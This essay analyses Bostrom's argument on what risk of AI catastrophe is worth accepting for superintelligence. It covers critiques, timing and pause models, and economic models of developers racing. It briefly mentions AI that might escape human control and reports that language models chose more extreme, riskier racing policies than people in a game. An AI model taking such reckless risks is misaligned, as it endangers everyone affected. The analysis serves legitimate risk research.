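The 97% cutoff applies only if a successful launch is certain to give everyone a very long life. If there is only a 1-in-10 chance of this, and people otherwise live as long as they would have anyway, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 176 years and the cutoff is still 77%. At a 1-in-100 chance, the cutoff falls to 25%. So Bostrom's argument can hold despite considerable doubt about the medicine if people value all years equally. With a 3% discount rate, though, a 1-in-10 chance of a 1,400-year life justifies a risk of only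 7%.

Superintelligence may also not be the only way to live much longer. If ordinary medicine, perhaps with help from weaker AI, had a 20% chance of giving people alive today the same lifespans, life expectancy without superintelligence would be 312 years, and the cutoff would fall from 97% to 78%. Bostrom accepts that a foreseeable breakthrough against ageing would be a good reason to launch later, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is.

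The bad outcome may also be worse or less severe than the extinction Bostrom assumes. Some critics worry that a few people could use AI to dominate everyone else forever, which might be worse than death. If the bad outcome were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the cutoff for acceptable risk would be 49%. But Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

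### Imposing the gamble on people who refuse it

A heart patient can refuse the operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent", and finds this attitude shockingly elitist.

Häggström had set out his own view a year earlier in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), which imagines a taxi driver who reaches a rising drawbridge and offers to jump it, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. The example shows that a driver should ask first, but we can't use it to judge how much risk a large prize might justify, because the prize here is so small. For someone with 40 years left to live, five more minutes would justify a risk of only about 1 in 4 million.

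Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even Häggström thinks may go too far. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. On this view, a larger prize increases the acceptable risk only if it persuades people to accept that risk.

Holding back also imposes a loss on people who never agreed to it. A dying patient who would gladly take the gamble loses that chance if others forbid it. This loss is real, but most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and a developer who causes a catastrophe kills people who might have lived for decades. Even if a majority voted for the gamble, billions of people would be exposed to a risk they had rejected.

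Häggström also doubts that many people would want the trade. He expects the average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would not name a figure such as 20%, or even 1%. This is his guess, not a survey result. But a planner who overrules such people for their own good is being paternalistic, and Bostrom's models mostly measure how long and how well people live, leaving out much else that they want.

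### What Bostrom claims for the 97%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. His simplest model, like Jones's planner, therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with very long lives for the remaining 3%. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, and the first is even worse for anyone who cares at all about humanity's future.

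Bostrom replies that he never called a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that, on its assumptions, life expectancy rises at any risk below that level. It leaves out the diminishing value of extra years and how unequally people would share the benefits, so he builds more complicated models. He adds that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not. He also says that many people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

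He is right about what the formula shows. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is less helpful to a company deciding whether to launch its own system, because the company itself would be taking the action that kills them.

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that he would not endorse a purely person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it is useful to work out what one plausible part of morality implies before combining it with others. Häggström finds these disclaimers too convenient and accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom's approach is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and he states his standpoint openly in the title and abstract. But he also writes in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often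 worth accepting", which goes further than calculating a break-even point.

### If future people count

People alive today may care about those who come later. Bostrom considers people's love for their relatives in his paper, and he thinks that concern for children, which favours waiting, roughly cancels out concern for ageing parents. Häggström objects that this covers only people who are already alive, whereas he also cares about future generations.

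Bostrom has defended his approach by noting that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future, and often leave later generations with large debts. His critics answer that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to human extinction. This seems right, but a little concern for the future does not change the result much. Someone who values humanity's survival as highly as their own remaining 40 years should still accept an extinction risk of up to 94% for a 1,400-year life, if all years count equally.

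The impersonal standpoint makes a much larger difference. If humanity stayed at its present size for another 100,000 years without superintelligence, there would be 100,000 years of future life for every person alive today. Giving each living person another 1,360 years would add only about 1.4% to that total. If success did nothing for later generations, the cutoff would fall from 97% to 1.3%. For a future of a million years, the cutoff would be about 0.14%.

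Small reductions in extinction risk are valuable even if only people alive today count. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, notes that lowering the risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Such reductions are far more valuable if future people count too. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom valued a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point at at least 100 million lives, compared with about 80 if only people alive today are counted.

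An impersonal planner would still accept the gamble in some cases. If superintelligence would also make every later generation's life twice as good, the cutoff would return to around 50%. It would be higher still if humanity could not survive for long without superintelligence. When the choice is now or never, the future people whose loss makes extinction so bad may also have the most to gain from superintelligence. They lose much less from a delay, and Bostrom notes that in his earlier work even very long delays could be worthwhile from the impersonal standpoint if they made extinction less likely.

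## The case for more caution when a large prize can wait

The 97% cutoff is based on the assumption that a developer who does not launch superintelligence today can never launch it. A developer who could also launch next year has a much better baseline, which includes the chance of winning the prize later. In the earlier example, where success is worth 1,000 and a year of safety work would cut the risk from 20% to 15%, that chance is worth 850 if waiting has no drawbacks. With 850 as the baseline, the now-or-never formula gives a cutoff of 15% instead of 95%.

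### What a year of waiting is worth

Let V be the value of the prize and p the probability that launching now causes a catastrophe. The rate of safety progress, λ, is the fraction by which a year of waiting and safety work cuts that probability. Waiting a year therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by λ × p. Since a catastrophe destroys the prize, the wait saves λ × p × V on average. It also has a cost, D, the cost of delay. Waiting pays as long as

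λ × p × V > D

so the developer should launch once p has fallen to about

cutoff = D / (λ × V)

(A catastrophe destroys the baseline too, so V should strictly include it, but this makes little difference when the prize is large.)

Some costs of delay do not depend on the size of the prize. A company that holds back a finished system still has to pay its staff and the rent on its data centres. If these costs come to 1 a year and λ is 10%, the cutoff is 10% for a prize of 100 and 1% for a prize of 1,000. With the larger prize, each percentage point of risk means an expected loss ten times as large, while a year of waiting costs the same, so the developer should wait for a safer system.

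Waiting can also lose the prize for good, for example if a war intervenes or a rival gets there first. Suppose the chance of this is h a year. A launch today is worth (1 − p) × V, so a year's wait loses h × (1 − p) × V on average. The developer breaks even when

λ × p × V = h × (1 − p) × V

V cancels out, which leaves

cutoff = h / (h + λ)

If λ is 10%, the cutoff is 1% when h is 0.1%, 9% when h is 1%, and 20% when h is 2.5%. The size of the prize doesn't affect the cutoff, because a larger prize raises the value of safety and speed in the same proportion.

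Many developers face both kinds of cost. The table assumes that λ is 10%.

| Prize (V) | Delay costs 1 a year | Delay has a 1% yearly chance of losing the prize | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 9.2% |

A larger prize lowers acceptable risk if the loss from delay grows more slowly than the prize, and raises it if the loss grows faster. The loss can grow faster when the time spent waiting is itself valuable. Suppose success would give people 60 more years of life, and a year's delay would reduce that by 2.5%, or 1.5 years. They also live an ordinary year in the meantime, so the net loss is half a year. If success would give them 120 years, the delay would take away three years and the net loss would be two years, four times as large for a prize twice the size.

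### A prize that lasts for billions of years

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which is perhaps the largest prize anyone has proposed. He estimates that the supercluster has about 10 trillion stars and supposes each could support 10 billion people. Every second of delay would then mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives.

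Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to favor going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses only about a billionth of the prize. He calculates that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If a year's delay loses a billionth of the prize and λ is 10%, the cutoff is about 1 in 100 million.

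That figure assumes humanity is otherwise safe while it waits. Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises, adds a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. A successful superintelligence would remove this risk. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a successful launch has fallen to the level of the background risk. This again gives a cutoff of h / (h + λ), where h is the background risk and λ is the rate of safety progress. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, the cutoff is 1%, a million times higher than when humanity can wait in safety.

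Only dangers that AI would remove count towards h, so a risk of nuclear war that would be just as high after the launch gives no reason to hurry. The cutoff also depends on whose survival matters to the decision-maker. A government that fears its own destruction more than human extinction might put h at 1% a year, which would raise its cutoff to 9%.

Häggström writes that Bostrom's 2026 paper came as "a bit of a shock" to people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. But the paper quantifies a point already made in *Astronomical Waste*, that speed matters much more from the person-affecting standpoint than from the impersonal one because existing people may die of old age before the prize arrives.

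### Waiting when the prize is a longer life

In Bostrom's basic timing model, people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, which gives them the 40 years of his now-or-never calculation. After a successful launch the chance falls to 0.07%. Safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. His solution rearranges to

cutoff = now-or-never cutoff × h / (h + λ)

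where h is the yearly chance of dying before the launch. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the second factor is about 19%. (Bostrom treats the progress as continuous, which makes λ 10.5%.) The option of waiting therefore brings the 97% cutoff down to about 19%.

| Life expectancy after success | Now-or-never cutoff | Cutoff if waiting is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 6.4% |
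| 120 years | 67% | 12.8% |
| 400 years | 90% | 17.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 18.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 19.2% |

A larger prize raises acceptable risk in this model. Waiting gives people some ordinary years first, and those years count for less in comparison when life after success would be better. But acceptable risk soon levels off. The same happens if later life is better instead of longer. Bostrom finds that making it 1,000 or 10,000 times as good raises acceptable risk only a little more than a modest improvement does. A launch that is dangerous enough should still wait, however good later life would be. Once success is far better than ordinary life, the decision depends mainly on people's chance of living to see it, and they can die either from launching too early or during a long wait.

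The rate of safety progress makes a much larger difference. The table shows the cutoff for a 1,400-year life and how long a developer should wait if the risk today is 80%.

| Yearly cut in risk | Cutoff | Best wait from a risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, waiting lowers the risk so little that the developer should launch even at a very high risk. When it is very fast, the developer should insist on a low risk but can reach it quickly. Bostrom finds that the longest waits occur when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

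### Why impatience can favour waiting or hurrying

In the now-or-never choice, discounting future years always makes the gamble on a longer life less attractive. When the launch can wait, it can also make people want to launch sooner. These cutoffs follow from Bostrom's formula with a 1,400-year life and 10% safety progress:

| Quality of life after success | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
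| Same as now | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Twice as good | 18.9% | 24.7% |
| Ten times as good | 19.1% | 32.4% |
| Limitless | 19.2% | 34.3% |

If success only makes life longer, most of the benefit is decades or centuries away, so discounting shrinks it and there is less reason to hurry. If success also makes life much better, the improvement begins soon after launch, and impatient people dislike putting it off. At a 3% discount rate, each year of delay reduces the value of success by 3%, on top of the 2.5% chance of dying before it arrives.

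Bostrom then combines a doubled quality of life and a 3% discount rate with a curvature of 0.26 for years of life. If the risk starts at 50%, the best policy is to launch when it falls to about 21% if safety work removes 10% of the danger each year, or about 4% if it removes half. A 21% risk of killing everyone is still extremely high, though far below 97%.

### When to pause

Safety researchers today have to work on weaker systems than the ones they are most worried about. Bostrom expects their work to speed up once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, since they can then test the real system and use it to help with their research. He assumes risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, 25% for the following year, and much more slowly after that.

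In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until it arrives. The best pause before launching is about four months if the risk today is 5%, nine months if it is 20%, and 16 months if it is 50%. If the developer could also choose how fast to reach AGI, and the risk today is 20%, it should follow the policy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": get there immediately and then pause for 16 months.

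The lengths of these pauses mostly reflect his assumptions. He assumes that the two bursts of fast progress end at four months and 16 months, and those figures recur throughout his results. He gives plausible reasons to expect such bursts but no measurements of them.

Gan instead finds that the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start, as soon as AI can fully automate software engineering, if safety research is equally productive at every stage and its lessons carry over to stronger models. In Gan's scenario, this pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the computing power that was advancing AI goes to safety research. An early pause is better partly because the systems already running remain dangerous during a pause, and a late pause leaves more powerful ones running. Whether to pause early or late therefore depends largely on how much more researchers can learn from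 a finished system than from its predecessors.

The best length of a pause also depends on how dangerous ordinary life is. Bostrom thinks that near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous, perhaps by helping people build bioweapons, which would favour a shorter wait. A treatment for ageing would favour a longer one. If people could already expect to live 1,400 years, they would lose so little by waiting that, without discounting, even a limitless prize would justify a risk of only 0.7%. With a 3% discount rate the effect is weaker, but in one of Bostrom's scenarios with a starting risk of 50%, the treatment still lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3.

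### The value of keeping the choice open

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it makes the system no safer, because developers may learn how dangerous the system is. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from delaying an irreversible decision.

Suppose success is worth 100, the status quo 50 and catastrophe 0, and a system is equally likely to carry a 2% or a 60% risk of catastrophe. The average risk is 31%, so launching now has an expected value of 69. If a year of testing would reveal the true risk, the developer could launch the safer system, which is worth 98, or abandon the dangerous one and keep the 50. Testing first therefore has an expected value of 74, so the developer should wait unless the delay itself would lose more than 5.

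A larger prize can make this information worthless. If success is worth 1,000, launching even the dangerous system has an expected value of 400, compared with a baseline of 50, so a developer who can't fix it would launch whatever the tests showed. But if more safety work could cut the 60% risk to 10%, a developer who tests first and then fixes the system can expect 940, compared with 690 from launching now. When the prize is large, testing is therefore useful mainly if a bad result would lead the developer to make the system safer.

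Bostrom adds tests of this kind to one of his models. Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Developers should launch earlier after a run of passes and later after repeated failures. These tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

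Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the idea to a whole economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back, and would suffer continuing damage worth one to five times their output. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one will ever happen, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years.

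The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, and more slowly if it is improving faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. One reason is that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that faster growth makes a short delay less important. At a 4% discount rate, output that grows at 2.6% forever is worth 71 times the first year's output, and at 3.8% it is worth 500 times. A year's delay loses only that year's extra output in either case, so faster growth increases the prize much more than it increases the loss from delay.

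This result depends on the damage being large. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth should speed up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not it uses the technology. They note that if people learn mainly through use, a few early trials might be better than waiting. For AI that might escape human control, learning about the danger is harder than in their model, because years of safe experience with weaker systems provide little evidence about a much stronger one that nobody has run.

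Companies face a milder version of the same choice when they buy AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that may get only part of the benefit of later improvements if it fully deploys today's AI, because its installed system is hard to upgrade. Expecting faster progress can then make AI more attractive overall but deploying it now less attractive. The effect can reverse if the firm learns a lot by using AI in its everyday work.

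### People die during the wait

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die during a year's delay, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. Waiting can still save more lives overall. If a year of safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, it saves more than 160 million people on average, which exceeds the 62 million deaths even if superintelligence would have prevented all of them.

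Bostrom's models overstate how many people would die during a short delay. They assume everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 62 million deaths a year among more than eight billion people is about 0.75%. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of a few years. With the actual death rate and no discounting, the risk above which a developer should wait falls from 19% to about 6% when the prize is a 1,400-year life. A developer facing a 20% risk should then wait several years instead of the eight months that Bostrom's basic model recommends. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the 2.5% figure is more reasonable for waits of several decades.

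An average also hides large differences between people. If the launch comes two years late, someone with a year to live loses nearly everything they stood to gain, while a healthy 20-year-old loses very little. By this calculation, waiting is better for the population as a whole but worse for the people who die before the launch.

### Safety progress may stall

Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. With a 1% yearly chance of losing the prize, waiting is worthwhile when the risk of catastrophe is above 9% if safety work removes a tenth of that risk each year, but the cutoff rises to 50% if it removes only a hundredth. Gan shows that if the research achieves nothing, a pause only adds to the danger, because existing systems keep running.

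Gan points out that nobody has measured how far safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. That uncertainty can be a reason to try a short pause. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and waiting a year brings a 1% chance of losing the prize, which lowers the average outcome by 0.8. If safety work during that year is equally likely to remove a fifth of the risk or none of it, it raises the average outcome by 2. A developer who learns after a year that the research isn't working can launch then, having lost little. A long pause fixed in advance would be harder to justify, since it would continue even if the research was failing.

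### A pause can do harm

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances in a sudden, dangerous leap when the pause ends. If a pause makes the eventual launch more dangerous, λ is negative, and a larger prize strengthens the case against waiting.

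A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that people might put off the launch each time its date arrived, or the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting. Even a 5% yearly chance that a pause turns into a permanent ban would raise the cutoff to 33% at 10% safety progress.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, and many of them apply mainly to government bans. He thinks a leading company that holds back its own system runs less risk of them, partly because its pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up.

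## Why competition for a winner-take-all prize raises the risk developers accept

In the earlier calculations, a 1% yearly chance of losing the prize for good gave a cutoff of 9%. A company with several close competitors might put that chance at 20% or more. How much it would mind being beaten depends on what it would still gain from a rival's success and whether the rival would succeed.

### The timing rule with a rival

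Let r be the yearly chance that a rival succeeds first, and q the chance that the rival's system then causes a catastrophe. Let s be the share of the prize's value that the waiting developer keeps if the rival succeeds. This share is close to 0 for a company that wants a monopoly, but close to 1 for a person who mainly wants a cure for cancer, because the cure is worth as much whoever finds it.

Launching today is worth (1 − p) × V on average, while being beaten leaves the developer with s × (1 − q) × V. A year's wait still saves λ × p × V, but it brings a chance r of losing the difference between those two amounts. The developer breaks even when

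λ × p × V = r × [(1 − p) − s × (1 − q)] × V

V cancels out, which leaves

cutoff = r × [1 − s × (1 − q)] / (λ + r)

The table assumes that r is 20% and λ is 10%.

| Situation | s | q | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner takes all | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| The loser keeps most of the benefit | 0.9 | 0 | 6.7% |
| The same, but the rival is careless | 0.9 | 0.5 | 37% |

When the winner takes all, losing the race is as bad for the developer as a catastrophe. If waiting removes a tenth of the danger but brings a 1-in-5 chance of losing, waiting is worthwhile only when the system is more likely than not to be disastrous. If the loser keeps 90% of the benefit, losing matters little, and the developer can wait for a much safer system.

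In the last row, the developer would be content to lose to a careful rival, but this rival has a 50% chance of destroying everything, so losing leaves only 45% of the prize on average. Anthropic has used a version of this argument to justify building at the frontier. The argument becomes dangerous when both sides believe it. If two developers each put the other's risk at 50%, both will accept a risk of up to 37% when they launch. If each knew that the other would launch only at the same risk as itself, both cutoffs would fall to 17%, so more than half of the risk they accept comes from mistrust.

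### Who gets the larger prize

Because V cancels, doubling what both the winner and the loser receive does not change the cutoff. A larger prize directly affects the cutoff only if it changes s. Suppose the rival is safe, and part of the prize goes to the winner alone while the rest reaches everybody.

| Winner's private gain | Gain shared by all | s | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 33% |
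| 450 | 50 | 0.1 | 60% |
| 50 | 450 | 0.9 | 6.7% |
| 450 | 450 | 0.5 | 33% |

The prize is five times as large in the second and third rows as in the first, but the cutoff nearly doubles in one and falls by four fifths in the other. Developers should accept more risk if people come to expect larger monopoly profits from AI, and less if people come to expect cheap medicine for everyone, provided the developers value that medicine.

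A company's existing business has the same effect as the shared gain, provided the business would survive losing. A firm worth 50 that is competing for a total of 100 would still have half that amount if it lost. If success is worth 1,000, the same business is only 5% of that, and the cutoff rises from 33% to 63%.

### How a larger prize draws in rivals

The prize also has an indirect effect, because people compete harder for more valuable things. In the contest model that economists use most often, each contestant's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total spending. If a contestant spends x and its rivals together spend y, another dollar raises its chance by y/(x + y)². It keeps spending until that extra chance, multiplied by the prize, is worth only a dollar. With n equal contestants, each therefore spends

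V × (n − 1) / n²

In a standard Tullock contest, where each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, two identical contestants each spend a quarter of the prize in equilibrium. With five contestants, each spends 16%, for a total of 80% of the prize. If the prize is ten times larger, spending is also ten times larger, even with the same number of contestants.

A larger prize usually attracts new contestants. If the prize is V and there are n contestants, each can expect a profit of V/n² after paying for its effort. If entry costs 1, a prize of 4 therefore supports two contestants and a prize of 100 supports ten. Total spending on effort, excluding entry costs, rises from 2 to 90, which is 45 times as much for a prize 25 times as large.

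If this doubled r from 20% to 40%, the winner-take-all cutoff would rise from 67% to 80%. But the money might also buy faster safety research, and the cutoff depends only on the ratio of r to λ. If r and λ both doubled, the cutoff would stay at 67%, and developers would reach that level of risk sooner. A larger prize raises acceptable risk in this way only if it speeds up rivals more than safety research.

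The contest formula also leaves out catastrophe. If half of all launches end in disaster, winning is worth half as much, and contestants should spend half as much on it. The risk of disaster therefore restrains the race somewhat, though each contestant considers only its own loss.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the problem. Each of n teams has a skill level at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and that team's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. A team without rivals would choose complete safety.

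How far the teams depart from it depends partly on their enmity, e, which measures how much worse a rival's success is for a team than its own. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so e equals 1 − s in the terms used above.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss balance, and the risk of disaster is then

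1 − μ / (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. With μ at 1, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

The number of teams matters because a team with many rivals rarely wins, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own carelessness. A higher μ makes the race safer because cutting corners then makes up for a smaller gap in skill.

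In this model, risk rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. With two fully hostile teams and μ at 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows anything about skill, 33% if each team knows its own and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. However, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that public information is usually safer than private information, except in races where a small lead is very likely to bring victory. These more decisive races are also usually more dangerous overall.

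Armstrong and colleagues set the value of success at 1, so the size of the prize doesn't appear in their model. A larger prize raises the risk if it attracts more teams or if most of the increase goes to the winner, which raises enmity (e). At an enmity of 0.5, adding three teams to a race between two safe ones raises the risk to 60%. But the teams can't call off the race, even at an 80% risk, so the model is better evidence that rivalry reduces safety than that anyone would knowingly accept such a risk.

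### Leaders and laggards

Real competitors can see whether they are ahead or behind, and can wait before deploying. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy without danger. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, with e between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than cause a disaster.

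Higher enmity never makes this race safer. The effect of a close race is less predictable. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up. One that is somewhat behind may deploy its technology before understanding it if the technology has a fair chance of working, because the leader will probably win otherwise. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. When enmity is high, a tie can therefore be less dangerous than a small gap. The timing rule also makes followers less cautious. With λ at 10% and a winner-take-all prize, a leader that sees a 10% yearly chance of being beaten has a cutoff of 50%, while a follower that sees a 50% chance has a cutoff of 83%.

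Stafford and colleagues also find that making the technology safer can make disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, both states hold back from the most powerful version they could deploy if its risk of disaster is above about 20%, but always deploy it if the risk is below about 17%. An improvement that cuts the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore raises the chance of an eventual disaster. Further improvements lower that chance, because the states are already deploying the riskiest version they have.

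Here too, scaling all the payoffs equally has no effect. If winning is worth 100, losing 50 and a disaster 0, enmity is 0.5. If only the value of winning rises, to 200, enmity rises to 0.75 and the race is at least as dangerous as before. If the value of losing also doubles, to 100, enmity returns to 0.5.

### What a larger prize does to companies

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) varies the prize directly. Three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys all three. If they survive, each has a business of some value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Finishing early makes a company more likely to win that prize.

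| Prize, as a multiple of each company's other value | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 49% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 95% | 81% |

As the prize grows, the risk rises quickly and then levels off because the companies run out of computing power to divert. If the prize and the companies' other value grew in proportion, none of these figures would change. Adding competitors has a similar effect to enlarging the prize. The risk is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

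A racing company will delay another month only if the delay reduces risk by 33 times as much as the companies would require if they chose a common pace. About nine tenths of that requirement comes from the fear of losing the prize. Most of the rest arises because each company counts only a third of the risk it adds.

Gan assumes the 75% risk, taking the figure from the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of the contest so that the companies spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore can't show that real companies accept a 75% risk. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead, a common pace still lowers it to about 4%, but the contest explains less than half of the difference on average.

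### When shared danger slows the race

Competitors who would all die in the same catastrophe have a common interest in avoiding it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when this interest is enough to restrain two companies that care only about profit. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and if either company gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

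Suppose safety research advances half as fast as AI can. At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10%. If both companies slow to the pace of safety research, each gives up 5 percentage points of annual growth. They cannot sustain that pace if outrunning safety research carries a constant yearly risk of disaster below 5%. A company that slows down alone gives up 10 points of growth, so above a 10% risk it would rather slow down briefly even if its rival never does, and permanent racing is no longer stable. Between 5% and 10%, the companies may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

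Doubling both companies' profits at every level of capability would leave their risk limits unchanged. If profits responded twice as strongly to progress, the two limits would double to 10% and 20%, and the companies would race at risks that had previously restrained them. A larger prize therefore raises the limits here only if it increases the reward for the next step relative to existing profits.

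Fiercer rivalry has a mixed effect. If a company lost 18% a year to its rival's progress instead of 10%, both companies would gain very little by racing, and they could sustain restraint at any risk above 1%. But they could still race at risks up to 10%, so they might fail to reach an agreement even when they had much to gain from one.

### Experiments with small races

In another group of models, developers compete repeatedly and copy whoever does best, so successful habits spread. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams choose between safe development and faster, unsafe development over many rounds. A team that chooses unsafe development risks losing all its gains. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is far larger than everything earned along the way. Under these payoffs, if the risk of that loss is above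 33%, both teams do better when both play safe than when both play unsafe. But a team that thinks its rival is equally likely to play safe or unsafe should still choose unsafe development at any risk below 78%. Increasing a prize that is already this large changes neither threshold.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people into a similar race. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them a step and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 1-in-5 chance of ending after each further round.

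Players often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk was 90%, and the researchers found no significant difference between that group and the group with a 60% maximum. Players' taste for gambling, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. An analysis of 338 players found that they were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so, and falling behind tended to have the same effect. This fits the theory that rivalry drives risk-taking, but the researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing.

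The experiment can't show how people respond to a larger prize, because the prize was the same in every group. The loser also escaped the disaster, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill winners and losers alike. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests leading language models on the game, with a prize of 100, and finds that the models follow more extreme policies than people do.

### Sharing the prize

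If competitors owned part of each other, losing would be less bad because the loser would still get some of the prize. If the winner keeps 60% of the prize and the loser gets 40%, s is two thirds, and the cutoff in the first example falls from 67% to 22%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model from *Racing to the Precipice* to study promises by companies to share very large profits.

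How much of the prize the winner must share to make the race safe depends on the number of teams. In that model, if μ is 1 and no team knows anyone's skill, two fully hostile teams become completely safe when the winner gives the loser a third of the prize. With five teams, giving away half lowers the risk only from 80% to 73%, because each loser gets just an eighth of the prize. To remove the risk altogether, the winner would have to give each of the other four teams 19% and keep no more than about 24%.

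Competitors could also share their discoveries. In Gan's model, companies that immediately published every advance would slow to the pace they would choose together, because none could get ahead. In practice, they would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

### Agreements to go slower

An agreement could lower r directly. If it cut the yearly chance of being beaten from 20% to 2%, even a winner-take-all prize would justify a risk of only 17%. But every member would be tempted to break it, especially if the private prize were large. When one of the three companies in Gan's model slows to the pace they would all choose together, the others still use 35% of their computing power for research, down from 50%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, whereas binding all three to the same rule would lower it to 6%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence,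 which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so Gan expects it to leave the incentive to race unchanged.

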